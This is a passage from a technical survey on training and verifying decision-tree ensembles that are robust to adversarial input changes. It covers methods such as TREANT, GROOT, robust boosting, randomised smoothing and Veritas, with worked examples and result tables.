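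Even with the right leaf values, a later split can give the attacker a new option. Calzavara and colleagues show this under squared loss with seven examples labelled -2, -1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first split sends the examples labelled -2, -1 and 0 to the left, but the attacker can move the one labelled 0 to the right.

- Ordinary training gives the leaves the values -1 and 2. The loss is 2 without an attack and 5 with one.
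- TREANT's values are -1.5 and 1.6, which reduce the loss under attack to 3.7.
- Splitting the right leaf again, on a feature the attacker cannot change, gives it two leaves with the values 1 and 2. The example labelled 0 would reach the leaf with value 1, for a loss of 1. The attacker now does better by leaving it on the left, where its loss is 2.25, and the total rises to 3.75.

The extra split makes the tree worse under attack. TREANT prevents this by requiring the example's loss on the right to stay at 2.25 or more. The leaf value then has to rise from 1 to 1.5, which lowers the total loss under attack to 3. Calzavara and colleagues call this property attack invariance and note that Chen and colleagues' method has no such safeguard.

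They compared a random forest of TREANT trees with adversarial boosting and with Chen and colleagues' method on three data sets. The table shows the area under the ROC curve against the strongest attacker, with each method trained for that attacker.

| Data set | Adversarial boosting | Chen and colleagues | TREANT forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Wine quality | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
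| Credit default | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Two of the scores for Chen and colleagues' method are close to 0.5, the score for random guessing. But the attackers followed one-sided rules with costs, whereas Chen and colleagues designed their method for changes of equal size in both directions. Calzavara and colleagues write that the method did consistently worse than adversarial boosting, but it scored higher on the census data at two of the four budgets. Part of TREANT's lead over adversarial boosting may come from using a forest instead of boosting, since ordinary forests usually withstood the same attacks better than ordinary boosted trees.

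### Exact scores and optimal trees

TREANT runs a numerical solver for every candidate split, which makes it slow. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) presents a faster algorithm called GROOT. It scores each split by the average Gini impurity of the two sides, weighted by their size. The Gini impurity of a group with a share p of positive examples is 2p(1-p). GROOT looks for splits with low impurity, which the attacker tries to raise.

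The averaged impurity is highest when the left side has the same share of each class. In the six-point example, one negative example always stays on the left and one positive example on the right. If the attacker places y of the two ambiguous negative examples and x of the two ambiguous positive ones on the left, the shares are equal when

(1 + y)/3 = x/3, or y = x - 1.

The whole-number solutions are x = 1, y = 0 and x = 2, y = 1. Both give an impurity of 0.5, the same as without a split, so by the exact score this split gains nothing in the worst case. GROOT solves this equation directly instead of trying placements, and then rounds to whole examples. Most of the remaining computation is sorting the examples, as in ordinary tree training.

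GROOT also tries more thresholds. If an attacker can move an example at 3.3 by up to 0.2, the ambiguity set changes at 3.1 and 3.5, so GROOT tests those two values as well as 3.3. The user sets separate limits for increases and decreases in each feature and can specify that only malicious examples move. That restriction suits spam filtering, where senders of legitimate emails have no reason to make them look like spam.

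Vos and Verwer trained single trees with up to four levels on 14 data sets and tested them with an L∞ budget of 0.1. Averaged over the data sets, accuracy under attack was 56% for ordinary trees, 75% with the four-case score, and 77% with both TREANT and GROOT. GROOT was about a hundred times faster than TREANT. On the spambase emails, ordinary trees scored 34% and GROOT 87%.

A tree can perform poorly under attack even if each of its splits scores well. On the sonar data, GROOT's accuracy under attack was 43%, while TREANT's was 50%. A tree with no splits would score at least 50%, because it always predicts the more common of the two classes and an attack cannot change its prediction. Vos and Verwer suggest that attack invariance may explain TREANT's better results on some data sets.

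Vos and Verwer (2022) therefore optimise all the splits together in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. Their method, ROCT, counts a training example as an error if it can reach any leaf with the wrong label. This removes the separate search for the attacker's best move, so a solver only has to find the tree with the fewest errors. On six data sets, the solver could prove that it had found the best tree with two levels of splits. The faster methods came close to the optimum, so a better search gains little for small trees.

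The same paper gives an upper limit on accuracy under attack for any classifier. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two examples from different classes lie at 0.50 and 0.65. The attacker can move both to 0.57, where a classifier can be right about only one of them. To find the limit, Vos and Verwer pair up as many such examples as possible without using any example twice. If 1,000 examples contain 50 such pairs, no classifier can exceed 95% accuracy under attack. Researchers can use this limit to tell whether low accuracy under attack comes from a weak training method or from an ε that is too large for the data.

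### Boosted ensembles and training costs

TREANT and GROOT train single trees, which can be combined in a random forest, and ROCT trains one small tree. Three of the methods train boosted ensembles. The first is the four-case version of XGBoost. The second works for both boosted trees and forests. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Yizheng Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces this method, which accounts for the attacker's cost of changing each feature when it chooses splits. A spammer, for example, might find it easy to add links to a message but hard to obtain an older account.

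*Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022) provides the third. Its tree algorithm minimises the number of training examples that an attacker can get misclassified. In the six-point example, this number is four for the first split and one for the second. Training time grows only as n log n with the number of examples n. PRAdaBoost, a version of AdaBoost, combines the trees. Guo and colleagues report that their methods are at least as good as other provably robust ones and run faster.

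*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, by Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), compares several of these methods on six data sets, with the larger ones limited to 10,000 examples. They tuned each method's settings, including the ε used in training, for accuracy both with and without attacks. They also tested the boosting method of Andriushchenko and Hein, which trains on a guaranteed upper bound on the loss under attack. The table shows the median accuracy under attack and, in brackets, the time to train the final model on one processor core.

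| Method | Ionosphere | Microsoft malware | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 83% (0.2 s) | 41% (0.6 s) | 10% (0.3 s) |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 80% (0.2 s) | 45% (1.9 s) | 3% (2.2 s) |
| GROOT forest | 92% (0.5 s) | 58% (3.2 s) | 76% (2.5 s) |
| Four-case forest | 88% (0.3 s) | 57% (4.1 s) | 73% (2.2 s) |
| Four-case boosted trees | 80% (0.3 s) | 46% (14 s) | 41% (3.1 s) |
| TREANT forest | 88% (48 min) | did not finish | did not finish |
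| Andriushchenko and Hein | 90% (36 s) | 60% (7 min) | 78% (47 min) |

The four-case score did much better in forests than in boosted ensembles. In boosted trees, it added nothing on Ionosphere and one point on the malware data. Gerlach and colleagues say they cannot explain why it failed to improve robustness in their experiments, although it raised the fraud result from 3% to 41%. Andriushchenko and Hein's ensembles did slightly better than GROOT forests on the malware and fraud data, but took over a hundred times as long to train.

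The absolute figures need some caution. Gerlach and colleagues chose each budget so that an attacker could flip about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions. On the fraud data, the L∞ budget was only 0.00015, yet an attacker could flip 87% of the correct predictions of the ordinary forest in the table. That forest had different settings from the one used to choose the budget, so the settings may matter as much as the training method. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can easily become more robust by mostly predicting the majority class.

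The slowest step for GROOT and the four-case forests is now computing a forest's accuracy under attack. With the exact program, this took 10 to 100 times as long as training, and tuning requires it for every combination of settings.

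## Boosted stumps and trees with guaranteed robustness

The exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues is slow because a tree with several levels combines features, so an attacker's best value for one feature depends on the others. Andriushchenko and Hein showed in 2019 that the worst L∞ attack on a stump ensemble is easy to compute exactly because each stump tests only one feature, and they train new stumps directly against that attack. For deeper trees they use a bound, which takes seconds to compute, while the exact answer can take days.

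### One feature at a time

Let Fₖ(xₖ) be the sum of all the stumps that test feature k. The ensemble's score is F₁(x₁) + … + F_d(x_d). An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can move every feature by up to ε, and moving one feature doesn't use up the allowance for the others. The lowest margin the attacker can reach is therefore a sum of separate minima,

Σₖ min yFₖ(xₖ + δₖ), with |δₖ| ≤ ε for each k.

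If this sum is positive, the prediction is provably robust. If it is zero or negative, the changes that produce it are a successful attack, so no input remains undecided.

Take an ensemble of three stumps:

- +1 if x₁ ≥ 0.5, and -1 otherwise
- +0.6 if x₁ ≥ 0.7, and -0.6 otherwise
- +0.8 if x₂ ≥ 0.4, and -0.8 otherwise

The input (0.75, 0.6) has the label +1 and a score of 2.4.

| Budget | Range of x₁ | Lowest sum for x₁ | Range of x₂ | Lowest sum for x₂ | Worst score |
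|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 to 1 | -1.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | -0.8 | -2.4 |

No change of up to 0.1 can flip the prediction, but a change of 0.3 can. The worst-case score drops only when the allowed change exceeds the distance to a threshold, and these distances are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.25. Just past 0.2, the attacker can push x₁ below 0.7 and x₂ below 0.4, which gives a score of -0.4. The smallest change that flips the prediction is therefore just over 0.2.

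With many stumps on one feature, Fₖ can rise and fall several times, so its lowest value may lie in the middle of the range. The algorithm sorts the thresholds within the range and goes through them from left to right, keeping a running sum and recording its lowest value. Sorting takes the most time, so the running time for T stumps grows as T log T. For an ensemble of 83 stumps that separates the digits 2 and 6, checking all 1,990 test images took 48 milliseconds, compared with 14.5 seconds for a general-purpose solver.

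### Adding a stump

The same separation helps in training. When the booster considers a new stump on feature j, the worst case over all other features is a fixed number for each training example, because only the earlier stumps on feature j interact with the new one.

Suppose the input above is a training example, ε is 0.3, and the booster considers a stump on x₂ with its threshold at 0.5. Call its left value l and its right value r. The attacker can put x₂ on either side of 0.5. On the left, the old stump contributes -0.8 at worst, and on the right it contributes 0.8. Feature x₁ contributes -1.6 either way, so the worst score is

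-1.6 + min(l - 0.8, r + 0.8).

An ordinary booster would use only r for this example, because x₂ = 0.6 lies on the right. The robust booster uses r only if r is more than 1.6 below l. Otherwise it treats the example as lying on the left, which raises l.

Finding the best l and r is easy because the loss is convex in them. Both terms inside the minimum are linear in l and r, so their minimum is concave. Applying a decreasing convex loss to a concave function gives a convex function, and the sum of these losses over all examples is also convex. The booster can therefore adjust l and r in turn until changing either one no longer lowers the loss. Andriushchenko and Hein use the exponential loss, but the argument holds for any decreasing convex loss.

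As in TREANT, the attacker perturbs the input after the booster has set the leaf values. TREANT considers one tree by itself, while this method also accounts for how the perturbation affects the output of every earlier stump.

The booster has to try only thresholds just outside the reach of some training example, at most two per example. If several neighbouring thresholds give the same loss, it takes the middle of their range. This solves the problem that a stump's threshold can sit right next to a training point without affecting the ordinary loss. If all the examples that can reach one side of a threshold have the same label, the best leaf value there is infinite, so Andriushchenko and Hein cap the leaf values at about 1.

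### Each tree's own worst case

For deeper trees, the attacker's problem no longer separates by feature. Andriushchenko and Hein separate it by tree instead. In each tree, they list the leaves that the altered input could reach and take the one with the lowest value, counted in the direction of the true label. The sum of these values can't be higher than the true worst case:

min over δ of Σₜ yfₜ(x + δ) ≥ Σₜ min over δ of yfₜ(x + δ).

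The left side uses the same input change for all the trees, whereas the right side allows a different change for each tree. A positive right side certifies robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because the worst-case changes for individual trees may be incompatible.

Two small trees show how this can happen. The first returns -1 if x₁ < 0.4 and x₂ < 0.4, and the second returns -1 if x₁ ≥ 0.6 and x₂ < 0.4. Both return +2 everywhere else. The input (0.5, 0.5) has the label +1 and a score of 4, and the budget is 0.2. The attacker can push each tree alone down to -1, so the bound is -2 and the input gets no certificate. But x₁ cannot be below 0.4 and at least 0.6 at the same time, so the attacker can bring down only one tree. The true worst score is therefore 2 - 1 = 1, and the input is safe.

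The worst-case attacks on different trees can conflict only if the trees have nearby thresholds on the same feature. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, therefore train "large-spread" ensembles, in which thresholds from different trees on the same feature are always more than 2ε apart. The attacker can move a feature only within an interval of length 2ε, so changing it can affect at most one tree. The attacks on different trees therefore use different features, and under L∞ the attacker can carry them all out together, so the sum of the trees' separate worst cases is exactly the ensemble's worst case.

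The idea comes from *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), which applied it to majority-vote ensembles by pruning ordinary ones. Calzavara and colleagues extended it to boosted sums by modifying LightGBM, and report that the resulting models are accurate enough for practical use. The restriction is mild when the budget ε is small but becomes severe as ε grows. If features run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.3, thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than 0.6 apart, so at most two trees can use that feature.

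### Training on the bound

Andriushchenko and Hein train on the bound itself rather than restricting the thresholds. For every training example, the booster stores the sum of the worst cases over the trees so far. It then grows the next tree split by split, choosing each threshold and pair of leaf values to minimise the loss at the stored sum plus the new tree's worst case. The minimisation is again convex in the leaf values. An example is included at every node it could reach within the budget, so it may appear in several branches.

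Because of these shared examples, a split that helps in one branch can raise the bound for the whole tree. The booster prunes such splits after growing each tree, so every new tree lowers the bound on the training loss, even with shrinkage. Training time grows with the square of the number of examples n, compared with n log n for XGBoost.

Minimising the upper bound on robust error penalises both a loose bound and actual vulnerability to attack, and the trained ensembles have little of either. With ordinary trees of depth eight on the cod-rna data, the exact robust error is 49% and the bound is 61%. After training on the bound, both are 21%. The gap after training is wider with ten classes. On the MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, the exact robust error is 12.5% and the bound is 15.8%. Computing the bound for all 10,000 test images took 4.6 seconds, while computing the exact error took five and a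 half days.

The next table compares four kinds of ensemble under L∞ changes. The trees have up to four levels. The column for Chen and colleagues refers to their approximate worst-case split score. Each entry gives the ordinary test error, then the exact robust error.

| Data set | ε | Ordinary trees | Chen and colleagues | Robust stumps | Trees trained on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7%, 81.0% | 0.7%, 13.1% | 5.1%, 10.9% | 0.7%, 6.6% |
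| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7%, 55.2% | 22.1%, 40.3% | 27.3%, 31.8% | 27.3%, 35.7% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 0.4%, 89.6% | 0.5%, 6.9% | 3.0%, 9.2% | 0.7%, 3.8% |
| Sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7%, 99.8% | 3.1%, 13.2% | 5.7%, 10.8% | 3.6%, 8.0% |
| Speed signs, 30 against 70 | 8/255 | 14.2%, 31.4% | 11.5%, 28.8% | 12.9%, 27.6% | 13.8%, 20.9% |

Trees trained on the bound had a lower robust error than those of Chen and colleagues on all eight two-class data sets. The two methods also use different losses and treat the attacker differently, so the bound may not account for all of the difference. Training on altered copies did worse than either method on the digits 2 and 6, with a robust error of 15.1%. Andriushchenko and Hein explain that an attack gives only a lower limit on the worst-case loss, and minimising that limit can fail to reduce the worst-case loss itself.

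The diabetes result is weaker than it looks. About 35% of the patients in that data set have diabetes, so a classifier that always predicts "no diabetes" has a robust error of about 35% at any budget. The trees do no better than that, and the stumps do only slightly better.

On the digit images, the robustness comes from where training places the thresholds. More than 80% of the pixels are either 0 or 1. Ordinary training puts nearly all thresholds close to these two values, where a tiny change can cross them. Training on the bound with ε = 0.3 puts almost all thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, so a change of at most 0.3 can't move a black or white pixel across them. This relies on the gap between 0 and 1, and training can't create such a gap in features whose values are spread evenly over their range.

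### Boosted trees and neural networks in 2019

Most research on certificates concerns neural networks, and most of it uses images. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore trained trees on three ten-class image sets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They fitted one ensemble per class and predicted the class with the highest score. To certify an image, they bounded the difference between the true class's score and each other class's score. Each difference is again a sum of trees.

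They compared the results with published convolutional networks, including those of Kai Xiao and colleagues, Francesco Croce and colleagues, and Sven Gowal and colleagues. For the networks, the table gives lower and upper bounds on the robust error.

| Data set | Classifier | Test error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Boosted trees | 2.7% | 12.5% |
| | Xiao's network | 2.7% | 8.0–19.3% |
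| | Gowal's network | 1.7% | 6.1–8.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Boosted trees | 14.2% | 23.2% |
| | Croce's network | 14.5% | 26.6–30.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Boosted trees | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| | Xiao's network | 59.6% | 73.2–79.7% |
| | Gowal's network | 50.5% | 65.2–68.0% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the trees were more robust than Croce's network, even using the lower end of the network's range. Xiao's networks could be better or worse than the trees. Gowal's were clearly better on both data sets where they were compared. The trees' figures for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST come from the exact solver, which gives them a slight advantage in a comparison of guarantees, but their quick bounds of 15.8% and 25.9% are still better than the guarantees of Xiao's and Croce's networks.

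The earlier robust trees of Chen and colleagues had robust errors of 31.2% on MNIST and 65.1% on Fashion-MNIST at the same budgets. Those trees had up to eight levels and the new ones had up to 30, so depth may account for part of the improvement.

Certified networks have developed further since then. *Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model* (2021), where "boosting" means improving, reports gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 over an earlier design whose units compute L∞ distances. Andriushchenko and Hein see tables of measurements as the natural use for their method and do not recommend trees for images. Their ensembles recognised some traffic signs from a few pixels, and they warn that shifting the pictures by several pixels would ruin the predictions. An L∞ certificate does not protect against such a shift, because the shift can turn black pixels white.

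### Budgets that features share

An L∞ certificate for ε also covers every L1 or L2 change of size ε, since no single feature can change by more than ε in either case. It guarantees little against larger L1 budgets. For example, an L1 budget of 1 lets an attacker turn one black pixel white, but an L∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole image.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, work out what happens under the other norms. A single tree remains easy: measure the distance from the input to each leaf's box and see whether any wrong leaf is within the budget. For stump ensembles, the answer depends on the norm. The attacker of the three-stump ensemble needs to lower the score by 2.4 and has these options, where the costs are distances to the thresholds:

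| Change | Cost | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 0.7 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| x₁ below 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| x₂ below 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.6 |

Under L0, the cost column is irrelevant. The check finds the largest drop for each feature and adds up the k largest of these, where k is the number of features the attacker may change. Here, changing x₁ alone is enough. This check is exact and about as fast as the one for L∞.

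Under L1 and L2, changing one feature leaves less room to change the others. The attacker therefore faces a knapsack problem, which is to choose the items with the highest total value that fit within a weight limit. Wang and colleagues prove that the stump problem is NP-complete for these norms by converting any knapsack problem into stumps, with one feature per item. The item's weight determines the distance to the threshold, and its value determines the drop in score. In the example, the smallest successful L1 attack has size just over 0.25, and it can either move x₁ below 0.5 or move both features a shorter distance each. Under L2, moving both features takes a smaller change, at 0.206. Calzavara and colleagues prove that the problem is also hard for large-spread ensembles under every norm except L∞, but they give an algorithm that is fast in practice.

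A standard knapsack method still gives good certificates. Wang and colleagues divide the budget into small steps and go through the features one by one. For each number of steps, they store the lowest score an attacker can reach by using that many steps on the features covered so far. To add a feature, they try every way of dividing the steps between it and the earlier ones. They give the attacker one extra step each time, so rounding cannot produce a false certificate. For stump ensembles with an L1 budget, the resulting errors were within 0.1 percentage points of the exact ones on five data sets, and the method was 40 to 120 times faster. For trees, they adapt the grouping method from *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which gives tighter bounds than treating each tree separately.

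Stumps trained for L∞ robustness did poorly on the L0 check. An attacker who could change one feature by any amount caused errors on 26% of the test images of 2 and 6, 96% of the breast cancer cases and all of the diabetes cases. Adversarial boosting, which trains against L0 attacks, was vulnerable to L∞ attacks.

Wang and colleagues also train on their knapsack bound. For the digits 2 and 6 with an L1 budget of 1, the robust error was 99% for ordinary stumps, 44% after L∞ training and 33% after L1 training. Standard test error rose from 2.8% to 3.9% with L∞ training and 7.7% with L1 training. Deeper trees did worse than stumps under L1, although they did better under L∞. On sandals and sneakers with an L1 budget of 0.5, the robust error was 65% for trees and 32% for stumps. But the tree ensembles had only five trees each, while the stump ensembles had 40 stumps, so this is poor evidence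 about trees in general.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing, a technique from work on neural networks, avoids the knapsack problem by certifying a different classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input and gives the answer that the original classifier would give most often. A small shift of the input changes the distribution of the noisy inputs only slightly, so a clear majority can't disappear at once. If the winning class has probability p, the prediction holds for every change smaller than

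- 2λ(p - ½) in L1, if the noise on each feature is uniform between -λ and λ,
- σΦ⁻¹(p) in L2, if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

For a neural network, p has to be estimated, typically from 100,000 noisy copies of each input, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) compute p exactly in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*. The noise is independent across features, and so are the sums Fₖ.

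With λ = 0.5, the noisy x₁ in the three-stump example ranges from 0.25 to 1.25 and the noisy x₂ from 0.1 to 1.1. The table gives the score for each combination.

| | x₂ below 0.4 (30%) | x₂ at least 0.4 (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 0.5 (25%) | -2.4 | -0.8 |
| x₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 (20%) | -0.4 | 1.2 |
| x₁ at least 0.7 (55%) | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The score is positive with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.55 = 0.69, so the certificate covers L1 changes below 0.19. This is the largest possible bound, because lowering x₁ by 0.19 brings the probability to exactly 0.5. The original ensemble withstands L1 changes of up to 0.25 at this input. Smoothing does not necessarily make a classifier more robust, and its certificate does not apply to the original ensemble.

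With hundreds of features, there are too many combinations to list. Horváth and colleagues round the leaf values to a grid of about 100 levels and add one feature at a time, keeping only the probability of each possible total. With more than 500 stumps, this took 1.2 seconds for about 2,000 test images of the digits 2 and 6.

Training has to account for the smoothing noise. On the breast cancer data with strong noise, smoothing stumps trained on unaltered inputs gave 26% accuracy, while stumps whose thresholds and leaf values took the noise into account reached 100%. Horváth and colleagues also add boosting in two forms. The first fits each new stump to what is still missing for a certificate. For example, with λ = 0.5 and a target of 0.3, a positive example needs p = 0.8, so the booster uses the 20th percentile of its noisy score instead of the median. The second is a version of AdaBoost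 that raises the weight of examples without a certificate and takes a weighted vote of whole stump ensembles.

The table compares the boosted versions with Wang and colleagues' stumps on the same data sets. Each entry gives the ordinary test error, then the upper bound on the robust error.

| Data set | Budget | Wang and colleagues | Horváth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | L1, 1.0 | 1.5%, 35.8% | 0%, 16.1% |
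| Diabetes | L1, 0.05 | 27.3%, 31.8% | 22.1%, 27.9% |
| Sandals against sneakers | L1, 0.5 | 12.4%, 32.2% | 12.8%, 15.8% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | L1, 1.0 | 7.7%, 33.5% | 3.4%, 5.9% |
| Breast cancer | L2, 0.7 | 8.8%, 39.4% | 0%, 17.5% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | L2, 0.8 | 13.7%, 77.0% | 3.7%, 10.4% |

Smoothing may not account for all of this large improvement, since Wang and colleagues used 20 to 40 stumps, while the smoothed ensemble for 2 and 6 had over 500. The method also works only for stumps. In an ensemble of deeper trees, two trees can depend on the same noisy feature, so their outputs are no longer independent and the totals can't be computed feature by feature. Horváth and colleagues consider this limitation unimportant because trees did so much worse than stumps under L1 and L2, but that comparison used only five trees.

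Tables often contain categories such as occupation or marital status, for which adding noise makes no sense. Horváth and colleagues handle these with the L0 method, shifting the distribution of scores by the largest drop that a given number of altered categories can cause. On census data with eight categorical features, balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, fell from 77.5% without an attack to 61.7% against an attacker who could change one category and move the numerical features by an L2 distance of 0.25. On credit data, the same attack lowered it from 74.1% to 47.7%, below the 50% that a classifier gets by always giving the same answer.

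## Verifying ensembles that are already trained

Robust training and smoothing both produce a new classifier, so neither helps someone who needs proofs about an ordinary XGBoost or LightGBM model already in use. The exact mixed-integer program can take over an hour per input. The tree-by-tree bound is quick but often fails to certify inputs that are safe. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, by Chen and colleagues, presents a method that starts from the quick bound and tightens it step by step towards the exact answer.

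### Leaves as boxes

A leaf's box is the set of inputs that reach it. Two leaves from different trees are compatible if their boxes overlap, because some input then reaches both. The ensemble's score is the sum of one leaf value from each tree, so an attacker can only produce scores from leaves that share an input.

Checking the leaves two at a time is enough, because if every pair of boxes overlaps, some input reaches all the leaves. For each feature, the box with the highest lower end overlaps the box with the lowest upper end, so that lower end lies below that upper end. Every box contains the values between them, and choosing one such value for each feature gives an input that reaches all the leaves. This does not hold for every shape, since three discs can overlap in pairs without having a point in common.

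Verification therefore becomes a search over a graph. Its nodes are the leaves that the altered input can reach within the budget, grouped by tree, and its edges connect compatible leaves. A clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to each other. Each clique with one leaf from every tree is a possible outcome of an attack, and the clique with the lowest total leaf value gives the worst score. With the signs of the leaf values reversed, finding that clique is the maximum-weight clique problem.

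Three small trees show how the method works. The input is (0.5, 0.5), its label is +1, and the L∞ budget is 0.2, so each feature can range from 0.3 to 0.7 and all seven leaves are reachable.

| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | x₁ < 0.4 | -1 |
| A2 | x₁ ≥ 0.4 | 2 |
| B1 | x₁ < 0.4 | 3 |
| B2 | x₁ ≥ 0.4 and x₂ < 0.4 | -3 |
| B3 | x₁ ≥ 0.4 and x₂ ≥ 0.4 | 3 |
| C1 | x₂ < 0.6 | 2 |
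| C2 | x₂ ≥ 0.6 | -1 |

The unaltered input reaches A2, B3 and C1, for a score of 7. Adding up the lowest value in each tree gives a bound of -1 - 3 - 1 = -5, so the tree-by-tree method cannot certify the input.

Merging trees A and B improves the bound. Only three of their six pairs of leaves are compatible: A1 with B1 (total 2), A2 with B2 (total -1) and A2 with B3 (total 5). The lowest total is -1, and adding C's lowest value gives a bound of -2. Merging C as well leaves five possible combinations of three leaves. Their lowest total is 1, so no change within the budget can flip the prediction.

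| Groups | Lowest value in each group | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | -1, -3, -1 | -5 |
| AB, C | -1, -1 | -2 |
| ABC | 1 | 1 |

Overlapping boxes intersect in another box, so the merged groups can be merged again. Chen and colleagues merge two to four trees at a time, then merge the resulting groups, and so on. The bound is valid at every level and becomes exact when only one group is left. Reaching that point can take exponential time, so in practice they stop after a few levels.

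They can also tighten the bound without another merge by checking compatibility between neighbouring groups. In the order A, B, C, this check gives the exact answer of 1, because every leaf of A is compatible with every leaf of C. In the order A, C, B, it gives a looser bound of -2, because it never compares A with B.

For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, exact verification takes time on the order of the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. With 100 trees, 16 leaves per tree and two features, (2Kn)ᵈ is about 10 million, whereas nᴷ is about 10¹²⁰. Exact verification is therefore feasible for data with very few features. For an ensemble with 300 trees, 256 leaves per tree and the 28 features of the HIGGS data, even the smaller figure is about 10¹⁴⁵.

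### Speed and gap

The method tests one budget at a time, so Chen and colleagues search for the largest budget it can certify for each input. The search takes ten steps, raising the budget after a success and lowering it after a failure. The table compares the result with the exact smallest L∞ change for ordinary XGBoost ensembles, with the time per input in brackets.

| Data set | Trees | Exact distance | Certified distance | Certified share |
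|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.210 (0.01 s) | 0.208 (0.001 s) | 99% |
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.049 (0.06 s) | 0.042 (0.02 s) | 86% |
| webspam | 100 | 0.00076 (47 s) | 0.0005 (0.4 s) | 66% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1,000 | 0.057 (23 s) | 0.046 (0.6 s) | 81% |
| MNIST, ten digits | 200 | 0.011 (6 min) | 0.011 (5 s) | 100% |
| Forest cover | 80 | 0.028 (6 min) | 0.022 (3 s) | 79% |
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.0028 (68 min) | 0.0022 (1.3 s) | 79% |

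(The exact averages in the last three rows cover 50 inputs instead of 500.)

The method was about 3,000 times faster than the exact program on HIGGS and still certified almost four fifths of the true distance. Letting the exact program's whole-number variables take fractional values worked much less well. On the ten digits, this shortcut certified a distance of only 0.003 and took almost as long as the exact program. Checking neighbouring groups raised the share of the true distance certified for the digits 2 and 6 from 81% to 88%, but took four times as long.

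The certified share was between 70% and 100% for ensembles trained with the four-case score. At a budget of 0.2, the method certified 78% of the test images for a robustly trained ensemble that classifies the ten digits.

When there are more than two classes, Chen and colleagues compare the correct class with each of the others separately, as Andriushchenko and Hein do. For ten classes, this takes nine runs, each using the trees of two classes. Each run produces a distance, and the smallest of the nine is the certificate.

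The method also works for boxes other than a small cube around the input. If the box lets one feature take any value and fixes the rest, a certificate proves that changing this feature alone cannot change the prediction. Chen and colleagues used single-feature boxes to check images of individual digits pixel by pixel. Some pixels could not change the prediction at any brightness, but in the ordinary model there were others that the method could certify only against very small changes.

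### Searching one leaf at a time

Merging soon requires a lot of computation because the number of compatible combinations can multiply at every level. Most of these combinations have scores far from the worst case, so listing them does not improve the bound. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) searches the same graph by adding one leaf at a time. The paper's program, Veritas, uses A*, a standard search algorithm that always continues from the most promising partial solution.

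Veritas takes the trees in a fixed order and builds lists of compatible leaves. It gives each partial list an estimate, which is the total of the leaves chosen so far plus the lowest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree. No way of completing the list can have a lower total than this estimate. The lowest estimate among all the unfinished lists is therefore a bound on the worst score. On the three trees above, the search goes as follows:

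| Step | Lists and their estimates | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Start with an empty list | empty: -5 | -5 |
| Add a leaf of A | A1: 1; A2: -2 | -2 |
| Extend A2 with a leaf of B | A1: 1; A2, B2: 1; A2, B3: 4 | 1 |

The bound is now positive, which certifies the input before Veritas has completed any list. Adding C1 to A2 and B2 would complete one with a total of 1, the exact worst score. The completed list would also give a concrete input with this score, such as (0.5, 0.39).

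On a large ensemble, A* may run out of time or memory before it completes a list. Veritas therefore starts by counting only a fraction of the estimate for the remaining trees, which favours longer lists and produces complete ones sooner. It then raises the fraction step by step. Each completed list corresponds to a real input, so the worst case is at least as bad as that list's score. The true worst score lies between this score and the bound from the unfinished lists. If the bound is positive, the prediction is safe, and if the score of a completed list is negative, Veritas has found an attack. Otherwise the user can let the search continue or accept the remaining uncertainty.

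Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging on an XGBoost model that classifies the ten digits. They looked for the smallest change that would switch the model's prediction from one digit to another chosen digit in 1,260 cases, and calculated ten bounds for each. Veritas gave a tighter bound every time, and in 59% of the calculations it reached merging's best bound over 1,000 times faster. In 99% of the cases it proved that its certified distance was exact. The certified distance itself improved in only 15.5% of the cases, so the practical gain was smaller.

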